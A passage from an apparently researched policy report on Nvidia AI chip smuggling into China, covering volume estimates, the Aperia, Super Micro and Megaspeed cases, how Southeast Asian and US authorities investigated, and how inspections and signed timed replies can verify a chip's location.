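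Another approach uses listings from the Chinese black market, where dealers advertise openly. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But brokers can advertise servers they don't have, or the same servers as other brokers. Some of the stock may also be for buyers outside China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, from November 2026, describes Chinese companies offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong warehouses. At least one of these companies said it had sourced the chips in Malaysia.

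Epoch's version multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. At the geometric mean of each range, about 75 dealers would have sold about 1,565 chips each, for a total of 118,000. The low ends of the ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Epoch then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a broker.

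Prices are better evidence of how hard it is to smuggle chips than of how many are smuggled. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that supply was plentiful. Epoch allows for resale prices of one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. A low premium could also mean that buyers had found alternatives, such as renting chips abroad.

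Comparing the number of chips sold with the number that can be located works reasonably well for one company, but badly for the whole world. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so some 50,000 were unaccounted for. Globally, Epoch's median estimate of smuggling is about 3% of all existing AI computing power, so a 5% error in the number of chips located would exceed the estimated amount smuggled. Chips are also hardest to locate in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

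Researchers can also work backwards from the chips that Chinese models must have needed. Grunewald and Fist cite data showing that of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The developers of the other 20 could have used smuggled chips, but they could also have used Nvidia chips bought before the controls, weaker chips sold legally, or machines rented abroad. The amount of computation doesn't determine the number of chips either, since fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time. This approach is useful for checking whether a company's account of its own hardware is believable, but it can't separate smuggled chips from the rest.

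### From 140,000 chips to 660,000 H100-equivalents

Grunewald and Fist's working paper, which CNAS published in June 2025, was for a time the standard source. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. Their central figure was eleven times the one they gave in October 2023, when they put even odds on more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. They also wrote in the 2025 paper that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, which fits poorly with their lower limit of 10,000.

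ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch published its own estimate in April 2026 and compared the results. Brackets in the table show 90% ranges.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
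| H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, Epoch modelled its black-market calculation on the CNAS one, and all of them draw on many of the same newspaper investigations. If those investigations overstated the scale of diversion, every estimate is too high.

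Epoch's headline figure of about 660,000 H100-equivalents combines two calculations. Scaling up the known cases gives a median of about 530,000, and the black-market method gives about 700,000. Epoch gives more weight to the first, but the combined median is closer to the second. Epoch explains that both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them raises the median and narrows the range. A reader who trusts indictments more than interviews with dealers might prefer the first method's median of 530,000, which has a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

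### The effect of the detection rate

If investigators have found a fraction *d* of all diverted chips, the total is the number found divided by *d*. The number found is uncertain, because some allegations may be false and some chips may have been stopped on the way. The table starts from 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents, roughly Epoch's count, and shows the total if all reached China and if only half did.

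| Share of diversion detected | Total if all 300,000 reached China | Total if half did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 1,200,000 | 600,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 187,500 |

Epoch assumes a median detection rate of 25% for smuggled chips, with a range of 10% to 80%, although one of its footnotes gives the upper limit as 60%. It could not measure the rate for chips, so it drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which found detection rates of about 25% and 33% respectively. Epoch argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

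Applying a single detection rate to all cases probably makes the total too high. Investigators are more likely to notice a scheme that moves 80,000 chips than one student moving six, and two large schemes, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. Multiplying by four in effect assumes that several more operations of that size have gone unnoticed. The estimate also depends heavily on whether particular allegations are true. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the company's missing chips went to China. At a detection rate of 25%, dropping Megaspeed's 111,000 would cut the simple total by 444,000.

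### Southeast Asia's share

Epoch does not break its total down by country, but its list of cases gives a rough idea of Southeast Asia's importance. Megaspeed, which has data centres in Malaysia, accounts for 39% of the alleged volume. If the pass-through company in the Super Micro case was also in Southeast Asia, the two cases together would account for 89%. These are shares of what investigators found, and investigators had been looking hard at Malaysia and Singapore since early 2025. Smaller routes through other countries may have had less attention.

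The $3.2 billion gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records is a better starting point because it doesn't depend on who was investigated. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is 27% of Epoch's median. This estimate could be too high if some of the gap is lawful trade through Hong Kong. It could also be too low for the region as a whole, because it leaves out chips that went through Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia and servers that Chinese importers declared as something else. The cases and the gap may well include some of the same chips, so adding them would count those chips twice. A quarter of Epoch's median is a reasonable guess for Malaysia alone, but there is not enough evidence to estimate a percentage for the region.

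### Diverted chips and rented ones

Epoch counts only chips that physically moved into China, not those that Chinese customers use in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both, but separately. It estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) through legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and remote access. The last two make up most of the total. Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of the computing power inside China, but less than a quarter of ChinaTalk's total.

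Other databases record where chips are or who owns them, but not who uses them. Epoch AI's work with customs records, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, suggests that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI also has a database of who owns the chips, but warns that most leading AI developers do not own the ones they use. The roughly 100,000 chips that Tencent rents from Oracle would therefore count as Oracle's in the ownership data and as the host countries' in the import data, and they would not appear in any estimate of smuggling. If the November 2026 rule ends such leases, the smuggling estimates will not fall, and they could rise if companies that lose rented chips abroad try to replace them with smuggled ones at home.

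## Investigations and court cases: how chips were allegedly diverted

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the diverted chips on Epoch's list, and neither has gone to trial. As of 9 December 2026, only one defendant in these cases, a former Super Micro contractor, had pleaded guilty.

The other accusations range from criminal charges to remarks by unnamed officials. An American grand jury can charge someone if it finds probable cause, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. BIS can put a company on the Entity List without going to court if officials have reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US security or foreign policy. Newspapers decide for themselves how much evidence they need before publishing an accusation.

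| Case | Alleged route | Size | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia Group and Luxuriate Your Life | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | about $390 million | four people and four companies charged in Singapore |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | bought servers from Aperia | 917 servers | one person and two companies charged in Singapore |
| Super Micro associates | a Southeast Asian front company to China | over $2.5 billion | one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
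| Megaspeed | Southeast Asia to China | disputed | blacklisted and under investigation, not charged |

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps further. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*) over transactions that Fortune put at about $390 million. The men were Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia Group, a set of three Singapore companies; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the group's head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life.

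Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the Aperia executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would keep its servers and lease them to others. The headquarters test took effect that same month, which gave anyone buying for a Chinese company a new reason to hide it, though the timing may be a coincidence.

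Investigators traced the servers to Malaysia but still did not know where they went next when K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, discussed the case in March 2025. A court could convict the men of lying to suppliers without establishing where the servers ended up, so a conviction would not prove that any chips had reached China.

In April 2026, prosecutors also charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. In July, they charged the three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life with false representation, and added money laundering charges against the Aperia executives. Police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

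On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Aperia sold 917 servers to two companies that Shi helped to run: Superphi, as a director, and NJ Global Financial, as chief operating officer. They made the purchases in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each server held eight GPUs, as H100 servers usually do, the companies bought about 7,300 GPUs.

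Shi faces 41 counts of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The charge is not smuggling, although Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (2026) called these "smuggled servers" in its headline. Prosecutors argue that Aperia got the servers by fraud, which made them the proceeds of crime, and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Aperia was buying servers over the same period, so the 917 servers may well be part of the $390 million trade, in which case adding the two figures would count the same machines twice.

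### Super Micro servers in American courts

The largest American case concerns people who worked for Super Micro, the company that made the servers. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan filed an indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says the servers were assembled in the United States.

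Prosecutors allege that the three used a Southeast Asian company, which they call "Company-1", as a front. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives to order servers from Super Micro that required a licence for sale to China, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. On paper this was an ordinary sale to a Southeast Asian customer, and if the allegation is true, the purchase orders were arranged by the people best placed to question them.

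The most serious charge, conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that it is a victim of the scheme and that its own investigation found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of it.

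Later in March the Justice Department charged three other people with trying to send servers to China. The indictment includes a purchase order from December 2023 with the supplier's name blacked out. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched the model number on the order to a server on Super Micro's website. That identification is probably right, but it comes from a trade magazine, not the prosecutors. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro of anything in this case either.

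In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 Super Micro servers with Blackwell Ultra chips, 74 of which had reached China before customs officers stopped the rest. Prior (2026) reports in *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* that the accused allegedly used forged records of data-centre inspections to clear the servers for export. The accused include two former employees of Super Micro in Taiwan and one former employee of Nvidia. Prosecutors charged them with forgery and breach of trust because sending AI chips to China without permission was not itself a crime in Taiwan.

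Taiwan relies on American support against China, and few scholars would say it hedges the way Singapore does. Yet breaching American export controls is not in itself a crime in either place, so prosecutors in both charged people for the deception instead. The absence of such a crime is therefore poor evidence of hedging.

### What Megaspeed bought

Malaysia's trade minister at first had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, in the week before Washington announced the November 2026 rule. He was back in the post by early December. American officials accuse Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

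Accounts of Megaspeed's purchases differ by billions of dollars because they count different things. The highest figure, $13.3 billion, comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. According to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026), the records cover 110 contracts approved in 2024 and 2025, but approval does not show that the equipment was delivered. The records also include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

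Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. That is close to the roughly $3.1 million per rack in the Jakarta deal, so the systems were probably racks of 72 chips and the "deposit" was probably their full price. The 440 systems could be some of the 615. If they are, and if the $13.3 billion includes both entries in full, that total counts the 440 systems twice.

Another figure given for Megaspeed's purchases is $7.5 billion, a little over half the contract total. That would make sense if it covers hardware that suppliers actually sold to the company. The 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed is known to have imported would have cost less, roughly $4.6 billion at the reported average price of about $34,000 each. That estimate covers what Megaspeed brought into Southeast Asia, not how much of it went on to China.

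### The links to Alibaba and Inspur

The deposit and the Blackwell order both involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The best evidence of its connection to Megaspeed is in public company registers. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex under an agreement of 18 June 2024. Apex would have a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

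Such a pledge suggests that Apex had lent or advanced money to Speedmatrix, though it could also secure a promise to provide a service. In May 2026, Culper Research, an American investment firm, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to profit if investors believed the report. The company filings support a financial link but not the sums alleged.

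According to Tan, the New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL-owned data centre in Johor. The arrangement was probably lawful at the time if Megaspeed bought the chips for its own cloud business and rented them to Alibaba, but not if Apex was the real buyer and had no licence. A large advance payment for particular machines makes it more plausible that Apex was the buyer, but customers such as Tencent also prepay for ordinary rentals.

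If the chips stayed in Johor, they were not diverted into China in either case, and Reuters' records do not make clear whether any of the hardware entered mainland China. Alibaba and Megaspeed deny violating US restrictions, and the Chinese government dismisses the smuggling claims as a smear.

The connection with Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, is much less clear. The News International names the company alongside Alibaba in its headline but describes no transaction with it. Inspur has been on the Entity List since 2023, but a business link alone does not show that it received controlled American goods.

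### The empty racks in Indonesia

Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets at the end of 2024. Besides Speedmatrix, the relevant ones are PT Megaspeed International Indonesia and Megaspeed (Thailand). Little is publicly known about what the Thai company did. The Indonesian company shared an office in South Jakarta with the data-centre company MettaDC and rented space in an industrial estate about 45 kilometres east of the city.

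Indonesian police searched the subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no GPUs, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The article's source, a senior Indonesian official not authorised to speak to the press, also alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed's companies bought probably went to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. The police officers the newspaper approached declined to comment or did not reply.

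The empty racks fit the official's theory, but Megaspeed could also have bought them for chips that never came, because Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Shipping records showing that GPUs arrived in Indonesia would rule this out, but nobody has published any.

Private jets could have carried only a small part of the missing hardware. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia could not locate would weigh some 800 tonnes in such servers. A large private jet carries about three tonnes, so moving them all would take well over 200 flights. Smugglers could cut the weight by removing the chips from the servers, but they would still need many trips. The official's account of where the hardware went also fits poorly with Nvidia's finding that more than half of it was at Megaspeed's sites.

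### The December indictment

On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, together with Liaw and Chang. The superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case, adds only Shao as a defendant. Prosecutors gave the same figure for the servers, $2.5 billion, as they had in March.

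Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he placed the orders through companies he owned to hide who the servers were for. The conspirators allegedly set up replicas to satisfy American inspectors after the real servers had left. According to the Justice Department, one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

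Some of the evidence comes from messages between Shao and Liaw. In one exchange about "the beautiful boss", Shao sent a photograph that included Alice Huang. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that she is the Megaspeed owner whom the indictment calls "Owner-1", according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The messages suggest that Liaw knew Megaspeed was involved. Prosecutors will need other evidence, such as freight records or serial numbers, to prove that particular servers reached China.

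Shao, like Chang, is a fugitive. Neither Alice Huang nor Megaspeed is a defendant. Megaspeed did not immediately comment on the indictment, but in November it said its business was lawful and that it had systems for complying with the export controls. It has also said that Huang left on 30 August 2025 and that outside lawyers are conducting an internal investigation.

Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed from its business since February 2025. In November it had said that Megaspeed had never been a customer. Both statements can be true if Megaspeed placed its orders under other companies' names, as prosecutors allege. Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. A week earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion through Megaspeed. Nvidia has since delayed a quarterly filing while it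 examines possible export-control violations.

The indictment is still an accusation, but it is the strongest public evidence against Megaspeed so far because prosecutors now have to prove what they allege, at least against Liaw. With Shao and Chang out of reach, the trial may concentrate on what Liaw knew in California and leave much of what happened in Southeast Asia unexamined.

### The blacklisting of November 2026

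A few weeks before the indictment, between 17 and 24 November, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed; its units in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand; Alibaba's subsidiary Apex; Swiftdata in Singapore; and MSFusion in Malaysia.

A listing cuts off a company's supplies at once, without a trial. It does not establish that the company diverted anything, and the company cannot answer the evidence beforehand. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed some 17 months before the listing, so the listing had more effect on spare parts, other suppliers and landlords, whom Malaysia's investment authority promptly advised to avoid the company.

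### Who investigated and who waited

Singapore's police and customs officers opened an inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, before any government had asked Singapore to investigate. They learned of US interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June, when American officials came to check the company, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

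The anonymous tip may have started the inquiry, but Singapore was also under some pressure from American lawmakers. In January 2025 they had written to the president's national security adviser to urge strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, and they singled out Singapore. The government knew it might face such licensing if it did nothing.

The servers in the Megaspeed inquiry passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. Police needed records from the American supplier, Super Micro, and from the places where the servers ended up to find out whether the companies had made false declarations. The ministry says Super Micro gave them little, but the company replied that it had engaged with every request from Singapore. Police and prosecutors asked American officials for help with Super Micro on 7 July 2025, and from September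 the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. They decided that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. Prosecutors in Manhattan filed the first Super Micro indictment on 17 March.

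Either government could blame the other for this. Singapore let a central figure leave while the Justice Department was investigating her company, although the ministry says it has handled other cases the same way. The Justice Department was preparing charges against a co-founder of Super Micro while Singapore's police were asking for that company's records. American prosecutors must keep grand jury evidence secret, which may explain some of their silence. Super Micro's records might not have settled the matter anyway, because many of Megaspeed's orders were under the names of Shao's companies, if the December allegations are true.

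Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in Washington on 12 and 13 November, when the ministry made its complaint public. Despite the dispute, the two governments discussed Megaspeed at a senior level during her visit and agreed to keep talking, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026).

Malaysia acted much more slowly. Shanmugam said publicly in March 2025 that servers were going from Singapore to Malaysia and might then be sent elsewhere, and Malaysia formed its data-centre task force that month. But ministers first pointed to the lack of a formal foreign request, and the government did not announce an investigation of Speedmatrix until November 2026. Some of this delay had a legal reason, because exporting the chips required no permit before July 2025, but that does not explain why officials took another 16 months to ask whether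 the servers were still in the country.

Indonesia acted before Malaysia, but at the United States' request and without announcing it. Its police had the address of a company that had supposedly received large amounts of Nvidia hardware, and the search would have required little technical skill. No one has said publicly whether the police would have looked without the FBI. Investigators and reporters have given Thailand less attention.

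The United States also moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) describes the handover as a pause requested by prosecutors.

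The New York Times reported that the Commerce inquiry stopped after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators and told them that senior Commerce officials had approved of the contact, according to 黃's (2026) summary in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. The Commerce Department says those officials never told investigators to share information with Nvidia and did not interfere. Whichever account is right, Washington waited more than a year after the June 2025 check to blacklist Megaspeed, and no Southeast Asian government caused that delay.

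Hedging alone does not easily explain these differences. Kuik classifies Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia as hedgers, yet one started its own inquiry, another waited for publicity and the third waited for the FBI. Singapore has well-funded police, a suitable law and a reputation to protect. Malaysia had the data centres and the tenants, so it had more to lose from what an inquiry might find. Hedging could have made Malaysian ministers less eager to look, but no order to leave Speedmatrix alone has come to light.

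### Why the cases cannot show how common diversion is

A case reaches court only if somebody notices the shipment, a law covers it and prosecutors can obtain the evidence. Singapore's fraud case depended on an anonymous tip. Without it, Singapore's record would look better, even though the five defendants might still be in business.

More prosecutions can result from better policing rather than more smuggling. Suppose one country has 100 illegal shipments and detects 10% of them, while its neighbour has 20 and detects half. Each will record ten cases, although the first has five times as much smuggling. Singapore has charged five people, while Malaysia has announced no comparable prosecution over the servers that went on from Singapore. This difference does not show that chips leaked mainly from Singapore.

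The available cases are also a biased sample of diversion methods, because people who lie in writing leave evidence and are easier to catch than a company whose staff never discuss the destination in messages. Remote access to chips barely appears in the criminal cases because most lawyers thought it was legal.

The same hardware can also appear in more than one case. Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life bought from Super Micro, and prosecutors in Manhattan accuse Liaw of diverting Super Micro servers, some of which they now say were for Megaspeed. It is unclear how far these transactions overlap, so the sums in the different cases cannot safely be added together. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations charged with smuggling semiconductors since Donald Trump returned to office. For the same reason, that count measures the department's own activity rather than the amount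 of hardware smuggled.

Charges also lag behind the conduct by years. The alleged frauds in Singapore began in November 2023, and prosecutors were still adding defendants three years later. If charges rise in 2027, they will mostly concern shipments from 2024 and 2025, so they will be very weak evidence of whether the November 2026 rule has reduced or increased smuggling.

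## Inspections and technical tests: can anyone tell where a chip is and who uses it?

According to the March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case, the conspirators showed inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. If the servers had been genuine, the inspectors would have known where the chips were, but perhaps not who was using them. An enforcer needs to know where a chip is, who controls it, and who uses it for what. The Jakarta cluster was in Indonesia, an Indonesian telephone company controlled it, and a startup in Shanghai used it. Avellar and Grunewald similarly sort verification methods into checks on location, user and use.

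The table shows what the main methods can establish when they work as intended.

| Method | Where the chip is | Who controls it | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | yes, on the day of the visit | partly, from papers and interviews | seldom |
| Signed, timed reply from the chip | roughly, while it is running and connected | no | no |
| Customer identification | only the declared address | yes, if ownership records are complete | only the declared use |
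| Cloud operator's usage records | no | no | how much each account used, but not what for |

### How an end-use check works

BIS uses end-use checks abroad to test whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and are used as declared. The Commerce Department OIG, the department's internal watchdog, divides these into pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications. Before granting a licence, officials can find out whether the buyer has a real office and a building with enough power for the servers it wants, but they can find the chips themselves only by visiting after delivery.

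Avellar and Grunewald describe how a thorough inspection would work. The company first sends its licence, shipping records, a map of its racks and a list of chip serial numbers. The inspectors then pick chips at random, check their serial numbers against the list, photograph them and report any discrepancies. After the Super Micro allegations, Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to confirm that the machines work and that the people showing them round are who they claim to be.

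An inspector can detect a large loss by checking a small random sample. If 5% of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Nvidia could not locate about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs. With a complete list, an inspector checking ten GPUs at random would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one of those.

The list is harder to get than the sample. BIS holds licence applications and records of shipments from the United States, but until November 2026 a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent needed no licence, and many servers came straight from Taiwan. BIS might have had no record of a server shipped from Taiwan to such a buyer. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours should produce better lists of future deliveries, but not of the chips already there.

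American officers also need the host government's consent, since only Malaysian authorities can compel anyone in Johor to let inspectors in or hand over records. The Star's *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari* (2026) reports that Malaysia was ready to facilitate a formal request, which someone else would have to make. If BIS cannot confirm that a foreign company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes suppliers more cautious.

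A hedging government whose consent is needed for inspections can easily influence enforcement by answering some requests quickly and others slowly, without refusing any. The delay between request and visit would be better evidence of hedging than ministers' statements, but governments do not usually publish it.

### One officer for eight countries

BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officers posted abroad, one of them in Singapore. The Singapore officer also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand, according to BIS's *ECO*. The work includes all goods under US export control, such as aircraft parts and machine tools, not just chips.

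If the officer inspected two sites a week for 46 weeks a year, that would make 92 visits. Visiting each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres once would leave 37 visits for everything else in eight countries. BIS can send agents from the United States for important cases, but with this staffing, routine checks could reach only a small fraction of sites.

Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027 expect tougher export control enforcement* reports that BIS has requested funding to post 40 more officers abroad. Ford, a trade consultant, writes that BIS intends to nearly triple its overseas enforcement officers. Adding 40 to eleven would more than quadruple them, so the two accounts are consistent only if BIS already has 20 or more abroad. BIS describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no figure for Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full $450 million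 requested for the whole bureau would give it enough resources for its work.

They therefore look for checks that need fewer officials. Accredited private auditors could make some of the visits, or guide a data centre's staff through the halls by live video. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine a year for every 2,000 in one American study), so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Delivering a chip to an embassy would not show who had been using it before then.

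### What the visits to Megaspeed and Speedmatrix could show

In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The departments did not disclose the findings. The check was presumably at Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, since Singaporean officers took part. Agents there could read contracts and ask about customers, but they could not count servers that had been sent on to Malaysia or Indonesia.

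American officials seem to have visited a Malaysian site as well. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to the commerce secretary about a New York Times investigation, which reported that officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. If the report is accurate, those chips had not gone to China by then. It is odd for a cloud company to leave expensive chips in boxes, where they earn nothing and lose value, but the hall may not have been ready. A second visit could have shown whether Megaspeed ever installed them, but none has been publicly reported.

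Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could show which chips Megaspeed still has. Because Megaspeed is paying for it, the result would be more convincing if Nvidia or BIS checked the serial numbers against their own records.

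Malaysian officials made their own visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant. After suggestions that these visits had cleared the company, MITI replied on 13 November 2026 that they were part of its "regular monitoring" of the sector, but gave no findings (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

The visits could not have established much. Malaysia required no import permit, so the inspectors had no official register to check the racks against. They could count the machines in the hall but not any that had already been moved out. Speedmatrix was reportedly running chips for Alibaba, but inspectors walking through the hall would not have discovered this, because Alibaba's engineers could have worked remotely.

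Johari has since asked Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its chips. According to Bernama's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026), he said Malaysia needed this to enforce its rules effectively. Nvidia's sales records would supply part of the missing register. Malaysia could also build its own register by requiring importers to declare serial numbers. Its planned monitoring law would require developers to declare only how many GPUs they were bringing in.

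### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

A chip can help to prove its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. Advanced AI chips contain unique cryptographic keys, which they can use to sign messages. A location test uses the key in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
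3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the right chip answered, and the fresh random number shows that it did not prepare the answer in advance.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the limit is:

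maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Johor, 40 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. Light in a cable would need 0.4 milliseconds for the round trip. The reply would take longer, because cables do not run straight and the network equipment and the chip add delay. If it arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark. That rules out Guangzhou, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from Guangzhou would take at least 26 milliseconds, or more than 17 even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in empty space, 300 kilometres per millisecond.

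A slow reply is much less informative:

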